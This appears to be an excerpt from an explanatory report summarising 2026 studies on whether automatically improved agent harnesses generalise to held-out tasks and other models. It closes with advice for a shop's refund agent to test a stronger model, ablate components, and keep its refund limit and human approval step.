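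In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a bare harness and up to 20 rounds to improve it. The agent inside the harness always ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models could see results on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored the finished harnesses on 448 others. The bare harness scored 29.7 on these 448 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 46.3, just below the 47.5 scored by a set of human-built harnesses.

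About four-fifths of that gain came from search tasks, where the bare harness had no web search tool and GPT-5.6 Sol built one. Scores on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. The researchers had also chosen tasks where better harnesses helped, so a typical product would gain less. They ran each model once, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run cost more than $500.

Other held-out results are smaller but still positive. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that improving a harness on 50 tasks raised its score on 450 other tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%. Without one of the method's safeguards, the held-out score reached only 55.8%, because some edits helped only on the original 50. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), improving a harness on three tasks raised scores by 0.12 on those tasks, 0.06 on similar ones and 0.03 with a different model, with no clear gain on unrelated work. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness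 improved with Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 30.0% to 35.6%.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an improved harness lets a model solve new tasks or just makes it succeed more often on tasks it can already sometimes solve. With one attempt per task on a test about Chinese law, GPT-OSS-20B with an improved harness beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B with a basic one by 16 points. With 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller one 56%. On the hardest questions and tasks in two other tests, no selected harness beat the stronger model or setting used for comparison.

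A better harness can still let a model do a task it otherwise couldn't, by changing what the model gets to read. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the basic harness searched twice with nearly the same words and missed the relevant page in all 128 attempts. The improved harness used a name from the first search in the second, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

Raising a refund agent's success rate is valuable in itself, because each customer gets one attempt. But if the agent never solves a certain kind of request in many trials, and its traces show that it had the right information and tools, trying a stronger model is the better next step.

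After switching models, the shop can repeat its tests, removing one component at a time. It may find that the new model no longer needs a plan or a special search tool, and save money by dropping them. The $100 refund limit and the approval step should stay even if removing them raises the success rate, because they limit the damage when the model is wrong.
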